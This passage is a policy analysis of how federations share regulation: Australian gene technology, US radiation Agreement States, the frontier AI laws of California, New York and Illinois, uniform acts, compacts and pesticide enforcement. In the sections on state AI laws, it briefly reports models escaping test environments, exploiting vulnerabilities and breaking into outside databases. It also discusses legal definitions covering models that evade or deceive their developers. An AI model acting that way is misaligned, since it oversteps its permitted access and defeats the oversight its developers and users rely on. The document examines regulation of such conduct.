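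Someone who knowingly deals with a GMO without authorisation, and knows they lack it or is reckless about whether they have it, faces up to two years in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offence causes, or is likely to cause, significant damage to people's health or the environment. A lesser offence, punishable only by a fine, requires proof that the person knew the organism was a GMO but not that they knew they lacked authorisation. Breaching a licence condition carries similar penalties, and each day of a more serious breach counts as a separate offence.

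A licence does not cover every later use of the vaccine. The pesticides and veterinary medicines regulator would oversee its sale as a veterinary medicine. The scheme's designers left existing product regulators in place and gave the new regulator the work that none of them covered, mainly laboratory research, field trials and growing modified crops.

The regulator may delegate powers to state officials, but its small workload gives it little reason to. In June 2018 it announced a licence for a modified safflower under the label DIR-158. The office seems to number release applications in the order they arrive, which would mean it had received fewer than ten a year on average since the scheme began. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Quarterly activities report for April* (2025) records visits to two organisations with certified laboratories, and none to release sites, in the three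 months to June.

### Whether the scheme met its object

National reviews took place in 2006, 2011 and 2018. The 2011 review, by Allen Consulting Group, had a fairly narrow brief: how efficiently and effectively the Act operated across the country, and how it fitted with other regulation. It confirmed that the scheme's objectives were still appropriate, but not that the scheme was achieving them. The changes that followed were mostly minor and technical, and took effect in March 2016.

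Taylor and his colleagues examined Queensland's Act using new submissions and those made to the 2011 review. They concluded that it was achieving its object and found "no sense of current or imminent problems of consequence". Their main worry was the periods when state and national law differed. They invited public submissions for less than four weeks, then consulted the regulator, government departments and some of the biosafety committees that oversee research inside institutions. Their evidence came largely from people who worked within the scheme, who would notice confusing rules quickly but might be slower to notice ecological harm.

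The 2018 review drew on much more evidence. It received more than 320 submissions over three rounds and commissioned twelve focus groups and a survey of 1,500 people. The vast majority of contributors thought the scheme had successfully managed risks to health and the environment. The reviewers noted that the regulator had consistently reported no adverse events and high levels of compliance in its annual reports. After examining recent scientific publications, including a 2016 US National Academies report on modified crops, they judged that the weight of evidence supported the safety of the GMOs released in Australia.

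This evidence is consistent with a scheme that works, but it can't show how much of the good record is due to the scheme. Approved crops might have caused no harm under lighter rules, or under the old voluntary guidelines. The annual reports come from the regulator whose performance was under review. The national and state governments that run the scheme also reviewed it, with advice from an expert panel, and they described their examination of the safety literature as preliminary. Of the people surveyed, 48 per cent did not know whether Australia regulated genetic modification at all, so their trust or distrust is weak evidence of how well it does so.

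Some critics told the reviewers that they did not trust the regulator's independence. They said that advisory committee members had conflicts of interest, and that the regulator relied on data from applicants and filled the gaps with "best guesses". Others doubted that anyone would detect slow environmental damage after a crop went on sale. The reviewers replied that committee members must declare their interests and may have to leave the room. They added that the regulator also consults published research, outside agencies and the scientific committee, and can commission its own studies. They thought the existing powers over long-term monitoring were substantial, but recommended a scientific review of whether the monitoring arrangements were adequate.

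Other critics wanted less regulation. The law applies whenever someone has used gene technology, whatever the resulting organism is like. Newer techniques can make small changes that might have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding, and researchers and companies argued that regulating these like the insertion of a gene from another species was disproportionate to the risk. The reviewers recommended keeping the broad trigger, so that the regulator would at least look at anything new, but adding more tiers of control beneath it. The ministers chose a model of this kind in 2021.

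The change has not yet satisfied the industry. In a submission on the new regulations, CropLife Australia (2026), which represents pesticide and crop biotechnology companies, complained that genome editing still lacked a coherent and explicit policy. It wanted the law to exclude organisms that contain no novel DNA and could have come from conventional breeding. Officials were still drafting the regulations in June 2026, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026). Most of the 50 submissions the department received supported the main changes.

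## Letting states run a national standard for radiation

In Australia's gene technology scheme, one regulator administers the laws of nine parliaments. In the United States, by contrast, 41 state regulators apply one national standard to most radioactive materials. These include the isotopes used in hospital scans and the sealed sources that industrial radiographers use to look for cracks in metal.

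In 1959 Congress added section 274 to the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a federal agency, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), hand over part of its authority to a state by signing an agreement with the governor. A state that has signed is called an Agreement State. On 17 March 2026, Agreement States oversaw 14,916 of the country's 16,740 active radioactive material licences, or 89 per cent (Giantelli, 2026, *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses*). Indiana joined in September, which raised the share to about 90 per cent.

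### How a state takes over

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States* sets out the steps for reaching an agreement. The governor sends a letter of intent, and the state submits its legislation, regulations, procedures, details of its qualified staff and a draft agreement. After NRC staff review these, the governor certifies that the state's programme is adequate to protect public health and safety and formally asks for an agreement. The commission must then find for itself that the programme is adequate and that it is compatible with the federal one, meaning that it won't create conflicts, gaps or duplication in the national system. The NRC publishes the proposed terms once a week for four weeks and takes comments. Once its chairman and the governor sign, the licences pass to the state.

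Under the U.S. Code, the NRC "shall" enter into an agreement if the state meets these conditions, so it has little room to turn down a qualified state. The state then regulates under its own law, because the agreement ends the NRC's authority over the materials it covers. As with the coal mining programmes in *Hodel*, the federal government regulates where a state doesn't volunteer. Nine states, including Michigan and Missouri, still leave radioactive materials to the NRC. A state can also take on only some classes of material. Wyoming, for example, oversees 14 licences, while the NRC oversees 70 there.

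Indiana is the newest Agreement State. The NRC's *State of Indiana* (2026) put the proposed agreement out for comment in May, and the two sides signed on 24 September. According to the NRC's *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026), the state took over about 213 licences six days later. Governor Mike Braun said the agreement could lead to "more reliable and affordable power", although it gives Indiana no authority over nuclear power plants. States more often join because they already regulate X-ray machines and radon, and joining lets one office deal with all the radiation in a hospital.

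### What stays federal

Section 274 divides the work mainly by hazard. States can take over regulation of byproduct materials, which are mostly radioactive substances made in reactors and accelerators, and of source materials, which are uranium and thorium. They can also regulate special nuclear materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction. The NRC still regulates reactors, enrichment plants, imports and exports, and disposal at sea. It also keeps its powers to protect national security and guard against the theft of fissile material.

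When someone applies for a reactor licence on a federal site, the NRC must tell the state and let its representatives offer evidence and question witnesses. States can also regulate nuclear plants for reasons other than radiation, such as cost, but federal law bars them from regulating radiological safety (Heflin 2023, *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*).

Fusion has tested this division. Regulators class fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator, which most states have regulated for years. At the NRC's *Meeting with the Organization of Agreement States* (2026), state officials reported that Washington and Massachusetts had already licensed commercial fusion companies to build proof-of-concept facilities, and that Tennessee was reviewing an application for a commercial prototype. Sarah Sanderlin, who chairs the organisation, told the commissioners that the states were currently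 the experts on fusion. States can therefore regulate a new technology if its hazards resemble those they already know how to control. In a state without an agreement, the state regulates the machine and the NRC regulates its radioactive fuel.

### How closely a state's rules must match

*Adequacy and Compatibility of Program Elements for Agreement State Programs* (2018) defines the six categories into which the NRC sorts its rules. For each rule, staff ask whether the subject belongs to the NRC alone, then whether the rule sets a basic radiation standard or defines a term everyone needs, and then whether it deals with something that crosses state lines. If none of these applies, they ask whether leaving the rule out would disrupt regulation nationally or could expose someone to more radiation than the basic limits allow. All remaining rules go into category D. The last column of the table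 gives invented AI counterparts.

| Category | What a state must do | Radiation example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adopt an essentially identical rule | Dose limits; the radiation symbol | Definitions of a frontier model and a serious incident |
| B | Adopt an essentially identical rule, because the activity crosses state lines | Approval of devices sold nationwide | Safety tests for a model released nationwide |
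| C | Achieve the rule's essential objective; may be stricter | Reports of lost or stolen material | The 72-hour reporting duty |
| D | Choose whether to adopt it, within limits | Enforcement policies | How a regulator sets fines |
| Health and safety | Achieve the rule's essential objective; may be stricter | Interlocks on irradiators | A manual override on an AI system that doses patients |
| NRC | Leave it to the federal agency | Reactor licences; imports and exports | Controls on exporting a model |

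"Essentially identical" means that both versions must have the same meaning. A state may write "deterministic" where the NRC writes "nonstochastic", or replace the commission's name with that of its own agency. In category C, a state can go further than the NRC as long as it does not disrupt the national pattern. Under the same rule, West in the earlier example could shorten the AI reporting deadline to 24 hours but not lengthen it to a week.

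*How to Submit a Regulation Review Package and Incorporation by Reference (IBR)* (Bolger, 2025) describes two ways state officials can adopt a federal rule. They can draft their own version, like a mirror law, or incorporate the federal text "as may be amended from time to time", like an applied law. Incorporation is quicker but can introduce errors. For example, a state that calls its own agency "the Department" has to watch for federal rules in which that word means the Department of Energy. NRC staff review the state's regulations either way.

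A state normally has three years from the date a federal regulation takes effect to adopt its own version, which is a long time by the standards of frontier AI. It has six months for other changes, such as new inspection procedures. The NRC can set a shorter period for safety reasons, or have a basic standard take effect everywhere on the same day. In 2026 state officials feared that the NRC would cut the three-year period sharply, but NRC staff confirmed that it would stay at three years.

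In the summer of 2026, a dispute began over the national standard itself. For 50 years, users of radioactive materials have had to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already under the legal limit. The NRC has proposed dropping this principle (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the dose limits would stay the same and that the commission was only "removing the ambiguity". Eleven state attorneys general objected in *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026) that the proposal would also loosen the standard for radioactive air emissions from 10 to 25 millirem (a unit of radiation dose) a year.

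The proposal would also move some rules into different categories, which the attorneys general said could restrict states' power to regulate emissions on their own territory. The NRC decides which category a rule belongs in. If it moved a rule from C to B, states with stricter rules would have to return to the federal standard, so the national minimum would also become the maximum. A state official also complained at the June meeting that the NRC had lately brought states into its rulemaking only "after things had already been decided".

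### Scoring the states

The NRC reviews each state's programme about every four years. A team of NRC and state staff rates it on five indicators that apply to every programme: staffing and training, whether inspections are up to date, the quality of inspections and of licensing, and the handling of incidents and allegations. A further indicator covers legislation and regulations, and others apply to states that regulate waste disposal, uranium recovery or the design of sealed sources. A board of senior NRC managers and one state representative then considers the team's report, and its chair decides the overall result at a public meeting. The NRC's own materials programme goes through the same review, and the states' organisation was due to help lead one in June 2026.

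*Management Review Board Recommendation of Probation for the Mississippi Agreement State Program* (Dorman, 2022) describes what can happen after a state program is reviewed and rated poorly. Two weak ratings may lead to monitoring, which means more frequent contact with the NRC. One unsatisfactory rating, or three weak ones, may lead to heightened oversight, which requires the state to write an improvement plan and report on its progress. If the program is put on probation, the NRC also notifies the governor and members of Congress and issues a press release. As a further step, the commission can suspend or end the agreement and take back its authority. If a state fails to deal with an emergency, the commission can temporarily suspend the agreement without a hearing.

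In November 2021, Mississippi's radiation director, the head of its materials team and two inspectors resigned or retired. A few months later, a review team rated four of the programme's six indicators unsatisfactory and recommended finding the programme inadequate. The board instead found it "adequate but needs improvement", partly because the team had found no immediate danger and the state had started to fix the problems. The commission put Mississippi on probation in September 2022, only the second time it had done this to any state, according to the NRC (2023).

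The probation ended in December 2023, and by March 2025 reviewers had found the programme adequate and compatible. The new director, Ron Rogers, described the recovery to other state officials in *Being on "NRC Probation"*. He reported that his office went from 11 filled posts to 25 and that the state raised its fees by 25 per cent. But the number of fully qualified materials inspectors rose only from one to two, for more than 200 licences.

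Washington, one of the two states that have licensed commercial fusion companies, has had similar trouble. It was under heightened oversight from 2022 until at least August 2025. Jill Wood, who directs its radiation office, spoke at the same conference as Rogers and blamed, among other things, salaries 35 per cent below average and eight changes of supervisor between 2018 and 2024. The state has since approved a 20 per cent pay rise. Wood also warned that time spent dealing with the NRC leaves less for inspections and that the pressure can drive out more staff.

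These cases suggest that the reviews find serious failures and that states respond to them, but it is less clear whether the reviews find failures early enough. In 2017 reviewers marked three of Mississippi's indicators as needing improvement, but the NRC ended its monitoring the following year after a meeting with the state, and the next full review came in 2022. The NRC's *Agreement State Communications for 2026* (2026) include a March letter on extending the review cycle for programmes according to their performance. Longer cycles save effort, but a small office can fall apart within months if a few people leave. The reviews also judge how well a programme is staffed and run, so a good score does not prove that people in that state receive less radiation than they would under the NRC.

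### Australia's separate regulators

Australia's national regulator, the Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency, licenses national government bodies and their contractors, including the organisation that runs the country's research reactor. Each state and territory has its own radiation law and regulator for everyone else. Australia has no equivalent of the Agreement State programme, and the national agency can't take over a failing state programme because it has no authority over the state's licence holders.

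Governments have relied on agreement instead. The National Directory for Radiation Protection, first published in 2004, sets out common requirements on matters such as dose limits and which small sources need no licence. Each jurisdiction has to put these requirements into its own law, and the directory did not make those laws uniform. In 2018 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reviews countries' nuclear regulation at their request, recommended that Australia's governments do more to apply safety standards consistently across jurisdictions.

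The same federation has a single regulator for gene technology but not for radiation, and timing may be part of the reason. The states had been regulating radiation for decades before the national agency opened in the late 1990s, while gene technology had few established offices for a single regulator to replace. If this is right, a country that wants one regulator for frontier AI should create it before its states build their own.

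### What an AI version would need

Section 274 works because the federal government already had rules, licences and inspectors to hand over. An AI version would need both a federal law that imposed duties on developers and an agency competent to judge a state's programme. Congress could create both in one Act and let states share enforcement, as it did in the coal mining Act.

The scheme would also need a standard that different inspectors could apply with the same result. For radiation, inspectors in Vermont and Texas can measure a dose in the same unit and compare it with the same limit. Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. Tests for dangerous abilities are closer to what a regulator needs to know, but their results depend on the tools testers give the model and how hard they try to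 draw an ability out. Two states could therefore follow identical procedures and reach different verdicts on the same model. A national body could run the tests and states could accept its results, leaving the states to enforce the parts of the law that are easier to check, such as whether a developer met its reporting deadline.

Staffing would probably be harder than it is for radiation, because AI offices paying state salaries would compete with developers for the same few specialists. Agreement States already lend each other inspectors, and some of their staff work for other states as contractors in their off hours, which Sanderlin doubted was fully sustainable. But not every state has to take part, so a few strong offices would be enough to begin with.

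The split by hazard is the most useful part of the model. Training a frontier model would be like running a reactor, with few operators who could cause harm far beyond one state, so the national regulator would handle it. States would handle local uses, such as AI systems in hospitals, schools and police forces, because these have many users and states already supervise much of what those institutions do. For example, a state inspector can visit a hospital and check whether staff can override a system that recommends drug doses.

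The boundary would be harder to maintain for AI than for radiation. The amount of computing that makes a model dangerous changes from year to year, unlike the critical mass of plutonium, so Congress or the agency would have to keep moving the line. A company may also be able to move an ordinary model across the line by giving it dangerous abilities through further training or better tools, whereas a hospital can't turn its scanning isotopes into a reactor.

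Location also matters less for AI. If an industrial source goes missing in Mississippi, the people at risk are mostly nearby, and a local inspector can help find it. A fault in a widely used model can appear in every state at once. A state regulator that discovers the fault in a local hospital can order the hospital to stop using the system. But only the developer can correct the model, and under this split the state would have no authority over the developer. The state would need a fast way to report the fault to the national regulator, which would need to be able to act on one state's evidence before other states had seen the fault.

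## Copying a frontier AI law from state to state

A state that takes over radiation licensing has a federal standard to follow, but the United States has had no comparable federal law for frontier AI developers. Three states have legislated without one. California's governor signed a law in September 2025, New York in March 2026 rewrote its own Act to resemble California's, and Illinois followed in July. All three are mirror laws, but the states have no agreed national text and no ministers' meeting to approve changes, and none of them has promised to stay in line with the others.

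### How the text spread

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a new bill, SB 53. California State Assembly committee staff described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. When Newsom signed it, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

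New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), those amendments replaced much of the Act's text with language from California's law. New York dropped a rule that had limited the Act to models costing more than $100 million to train. It also left out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, but kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

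In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a close copy of California's law in February 2026. Her bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), included a public computing cluster called ILCompute, modeled on California's planned CalCompute. The bill that became law, SB 315, left out the cluster and added an annual audit. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, six days apart (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

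The first and last of the three signatures were just over nine months apart. Canada's governments spent years on a model securities Act and never brought it into force. The American states had an easier job because they could start from a finished text that required little that was new. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that followed industry practice became law.

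### What the three laws require

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the amended New York text published by the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers that meet the revenue threshold are "large" and have all the duties. Smaller ones mainly have to publish basic facts about each model and report incidents.

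| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a frontier model | Any non-government person or body that trains one, except colleges in the state doing academic research | Any non-government person or body that trains one |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
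| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California, from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
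| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except as shown above |

The core definitions match almost word for word. In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The laws also list the same ten topics for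 a safety framework, in the same order.

New York's lawmakers copied some wording that suits California better. In their opening findings, they praise AI's potential for "wildfire forecasting and prevention", though they changed California's next example from climate science to climate modelling.

Other drafting errors could matter in court. California keeps summaries of a developer's internal risk assessments out of public records by citing the section that requires them. New York moved that requirement to a different section, but its confidentiality clause still cites the old one. Illinois exempts reports by employees from disclosure under section 30, a general clause about duties under other laws, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Judges would probably work out what the legislatures meant, but a journalist requesting the documents could argue that the exemptions don't cover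 them.

The states also copied two weaknesses. All three laws require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but set a fine only for large developers that fail to do so. Their shared definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped a test environment and broke into another company's database without hurting anyone, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A state that drafted its own definition might have covered more or fewer incidents, but under the shared one, an incident excluded in California is also excluded in New York and Illinois.

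Lawyers reading the Illinois law disagreed over whether the states were converging. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes three states using "the same core regulatory template". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see another piece of an "emerging patchwork". The three laws have similar definitions but differ in their duties and administration. New York and Illinois make large developers register and share the cost of running the law, while California does not. The California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers, while New York's does not. New York's new office can also write rules and consider adding reporting requirements, so its law could diverge further without another vote in the legislature.

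A developer can comply with all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, for example, it also meets California's 15-day limit. The differences mostly mean extra filings and legal advice. This approach could fail if one state required something another prohibited, but none of the three has done so yet.

### The Illinois audit

The audit clause in Illinois's law closely resembles one in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. According to a summary by LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit by an independent third party, with the full report kept for five years after the model was withdrawn. Illinois enacted both requirements, but it lets the developer black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details before the attorney general sees the report, whereas SB 1047 would have let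 California's attorney general ask for an unredacted copy.

From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with proven competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever material it reasonably needs, but the developer may limit its note-taking and require it to work on the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

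The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules and its own safety framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework could get a clean report.

Even so, the audit answers an objection to SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Because the Illinois and California requirements are similar, an auditor who finds that a company has broken its framework in Illinois will often have found a violation in California too. California's attorney general could read the published report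 and investigate. New York would benefit as well, and neither state would have to set up an audit system.

Illinois doesn't license auditors, and its law leaves the meaning of "best practices" open. California has begun to fill that gap, although its own SB 53 doesn't require audits. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for licensed outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI systems for safety. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registered Californian auditor might be an obvious choice for an Illinois audit, although the Illinois law doesn't require the auditor to be registered in California.

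### How the equivalence clauses work

Each state has also prepared for a federal standard. Under an equivalence clause, a state accepts compliance with a designated national standard in place of its own rule. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a guide by a law firm, sets out three steps:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.
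2. A developer declares to the agency that it will follow the federal standard.
3. While the developer meets the federal standard, the state treats it as complying with the corresponding state duty. If it breaches the federal standard, it violates state law.

Suppose a federal agency adopted a 48-hour reporting rule and both California and New York designated it. A developer that chose the federal rule and reported an incident after 60 hours would breach both state laws, even though New York normally allows 72 hours and California 15 days. Guidance documents can qualify too, so states could enforce a federal standard that carries no penalties once a developer chose it.

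This works something like an applied law, except that an agency picks the outside text and each company decides whether to be bound by it. If several states designated the same standard and developers chose it, the states would in effect be enforcing one national rule. As a safeguard, New York also requires developers to send it copies of their federal incident reports when they file them.

In California and New York, the clause that lets a designated federal standard replace state rules covers only incident reporting. Illinois extends the clause to safety frameworks and audits, but a federal standard is harder to designate there because it must have equivalent incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits. A federal law that dealt only with incident reports could therefore replace the reporting rules in California and New York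 but nothing in Illinois.

Morrison Foerster suggests that these clauses may also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly preempts the state laws. A developer that can satisfy both with one report has a weaker claim that they conflict. The clauses would not help if Congress expressly preempted the state laws, as some federal bills propose. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI framework when the firm wrote in September 2026, so no one has seen how strictly the state agencies will read "substantially equivalent".

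### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of reported incidents until January 2027, so there is no official public count yet. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the best assessment so far. It describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence. Companies write and publish their own safety practices, public bodies check their claims, and lawmakers can use the findings to write better rules.

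There were plenty of reasons that year to want that evidence. The Carnegie team notes that models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It concludes that California must build the capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can automate AI research. It also lists basic choices still facing California, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. This is more a guide to implementing the law than a measurement of what it has achieved. Some of the people involved are also close to the subject, since one writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another for Anthropic, and an adviser for OpenAI.

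John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that mandated disclosure is the right place to start because AI changes faster than legislators can update detailed requirements. Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so when a company adds a better test for dangerous abilities to its framework, that test becomes enforceable without a new statute. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also favours this limited approach, as long as California keeps its definition of the frontier up to date.

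The same mechanism lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Public embarrassment may deter developers from doing this, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework. This is the main reason to doubt that transparency is enough, and California officials seem to share that doubt.

On 18 November 2026 California Governor Newsom's office released recommendations for going much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Under the proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use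 of AI to design its own successors. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents.

If California's legislature adopts these proposals, the other states will have copies of a law that California has replaced. New York's version takes effect only six weeks after the announcement. The New York and Illinois legislatures would each have to decide whether to follow California. Under an applied-law scheme, both states would get the changes automatically.

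### Uniform acts

American states have had a more organised way to copy laws since 1892, when the body now called the Uniform Law Commission began work. Its members, who are lawyers appointed by the states, draft a statute, debate it at two or more annual meetings, and then ask each legislature to enact it, so the result is legally still mirror legislation.

The commission is best known for the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers areas such as sales of goods, bank payments and loans secured on business assets. It wrote the code with the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Pennsylvania enacted it in 1953, and no other state followed for four years. New York asked for changes, and the sponsors revised the text in response. By 1968 every state except Louisiana had adopted the code, and Louisiana later enacted most of it, but not the article on sales.

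The code's record on amendments is uneven. The sponsors completed a new version of the article on secured loans in 1998 and proposed that it take effect everywhere on 1 July 2001. Every state enacted it, and all but four met that date. Lenders wanted the change, and they wanted it everywhere at once because their borrowers and collateral move between states. The sponsors' 2003 amendments to the article on sales lacked such support. No state adopted them, and the sponsors withdrew them in 2011.

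The commission also wrote a uniform law for software, at first as a new article of the code. After the American Law Institute pulled out, the commission issued it separately in 1999 as the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. Consumer groups, libraries and many state attorneys general thought it favoured software companies. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, and a few other states passed laws to shield their residents from it.

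For frontier AI, the commission could remove the drafting errors and give states a shared text to amend. It could also add an instruction, found in the Uniform Commercial Code but not in the three AI laws, that courts interpret the law with uniformity among the states in mind. This would take longer, since the three states finished copying SB 53 in less time than the commission normally takes to complete a draft. Legislatures also might not accept the commission's later amendments.

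### Interstate compacts

A compact binds states more tightly because it is a contract between them, which each legislature enacts as a statute. If one state accuses another of breaking it, the US Supreme Court can hear the dispute. Australian ministers' agreements do not bind state parliaments in this way. The US Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts, but the Supreme Court held in 1978 that this applies only to those that increase the states' power at the expense of the national government's. Opponents of state AI regulation would probably argue that an AI compact does this and so needs Congress's consent.

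Insurance regulation offers a working example. Under a compact that began operating in 2006, a commission of member states sets standards for life insurance and similar products, and a company can file a product once for use in all member states. The commission can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, without waiting for dozens of legislatures, and a state can opt out of a standard. More than 40 states joined, although California and New York long stayed out.

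In 2020 Colorado's highest court ruled that the legislature could not delegate to an interstate commission the power to override state statutes. The case concerned a life insurance policy that excluded suicide for two years, as the compact's standard allowed, although a Colorado statute permitted only one. An AI commission that shortened a reporting deadline might face the same objection in any state whose statutes set a longer one.

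Compacts also struggle to hold unwilling members. From 1980 Congress encouraged states to form compacts for disposing of low-level radioactive waste. The south-eastern states chose North Carolina to host a disposal site and contributed about $80 million towards it. North Carolina never licensed a site, and left the compact in 1999. The Supreme Court decided in 2010 that the compact gave the other members no power to fine it. A 1953 compact between New York and New Jersey on policing the waterfront had no rules on withdrawal, and in 2023 the court let New Jersey leave.

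California, New York and Illinois could still form a small compact with clear terms for leaving. A joint commission could receive every incident report, so developers would not have to file the same one with three states, and it could change the details of the reporting form without new legislation. The three legislatures would first have to agree on a single deadline and decide whether every member should require the Illinois audit.

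## Sharing out enforcement for chemicals and for AI

Even if California, New York and Illinois passed identical AI laws, they would still have to decide who investigates a developer that operates in all three. Australian governments have been dividing up this kind of work for chemicals since the 1990s, and most of the problems have come at the boundaries between regulators' responsibilities.

### Pesticides before and after the sale

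Australia regulates pesticides and veterinary medicines in two stages. Before a product is sold, a national body, the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA), assesses its risks, checks that it works and approves the instructions on its label. The rules for this stage are in the Agvet Code, an applied law in the states and the Northern Territory. Each state and territory has its own laws on how people may use the product after it is sold, such as who needs a licence to spray and how strictly a farmer must follow the label.

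The first stage has worked well enough that *Final Report of the Independent Review of the Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines* (Matthews, Astin and colleagues, 2021) proposed extending the applied law to the second. One of its examples is a herbicide whose label mentions only field crops. A grower in Victoria may use it in a greenhouse, but growers elsewhere need a permit from the APVMA. A contractor who sprays on both sides of a border has to know both sets of rules. The APVMA also finds it harder to control a product's risks, because the label it approves doesn't have the same force everywhere.

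Monitoring has been uneven too. In their *Decision Regulation Impact Statement* (2013), Tim Harding & Associates, consultants advising agriculture ministers, called the testing of produce for chemical residues deficient because some states and territories did none and relied on industry programmes. They saw no evidence in the residue data that their proposal to let users depart from the label in limited ways would increase the risk to health, but data with such gaps could easily miss a problem. In 2021, Matthews and colleagues reported that some states and territories had cut back enforcement significantly.

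The consultants also estimated the costs and benefits of several reforms over ten years. If states harmonised their rules but still made contractors buy a licence in each state, the costs would exceed the benefits by about $26 million. The consultants preferred a package in which contractors could use one licence everywhere and states still enforced the rules, with an expected net benefit of $66 million. Handing the whole job to the national government would at best have matched that. These figures mainly reflect paperwork and compliance costs, so they are poor evidence of which arrangement best protects people or rivers.

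Governments had been negotiating over matching state rules since 2009. In about eleven years they endorsed four minor measures, three of them minimum standards that each state could add to. They did not settle the larger questions, including how far users may depart from the label and who should coordinate the testing of produce. Several state and territory governments nevertheless told the 2021 review that the process was making appropriate progress. In 2008 the Productivity Commission, which advises the national government on economic policy, had recommended a single national regime for pesticide use. It repeated the recommendation in 2018 and asked governments to put the regime in place by the end of that year.

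Matthews and colleagues wanted one applied law to cover both the sale and use of chemicals, and wanted to bar states from adding requirements on the matters it covered. State officers would still do the inspections, because they know the local growers and contractors. If the states did not agree within 12 months, the national parliament should legislate alone as far as its powers allowed. The draft *Government response to the final report of the independent review* (Department of Agriculture, Water and the Environment, 2021) also lists the review's proposals for an extra $5 million a year for the states and a minimum level of resources for enforcement, but officials blacked out the government's answers before releasing it.

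A similar split could arise for AI if a national body tested models before release and the states policed how people used them. The national body might approve a model on the condition that nobody used it to give medical advice without a doctor's supervision. That condition would protect patients only in states that enforced it.

### A national register that depends on the states

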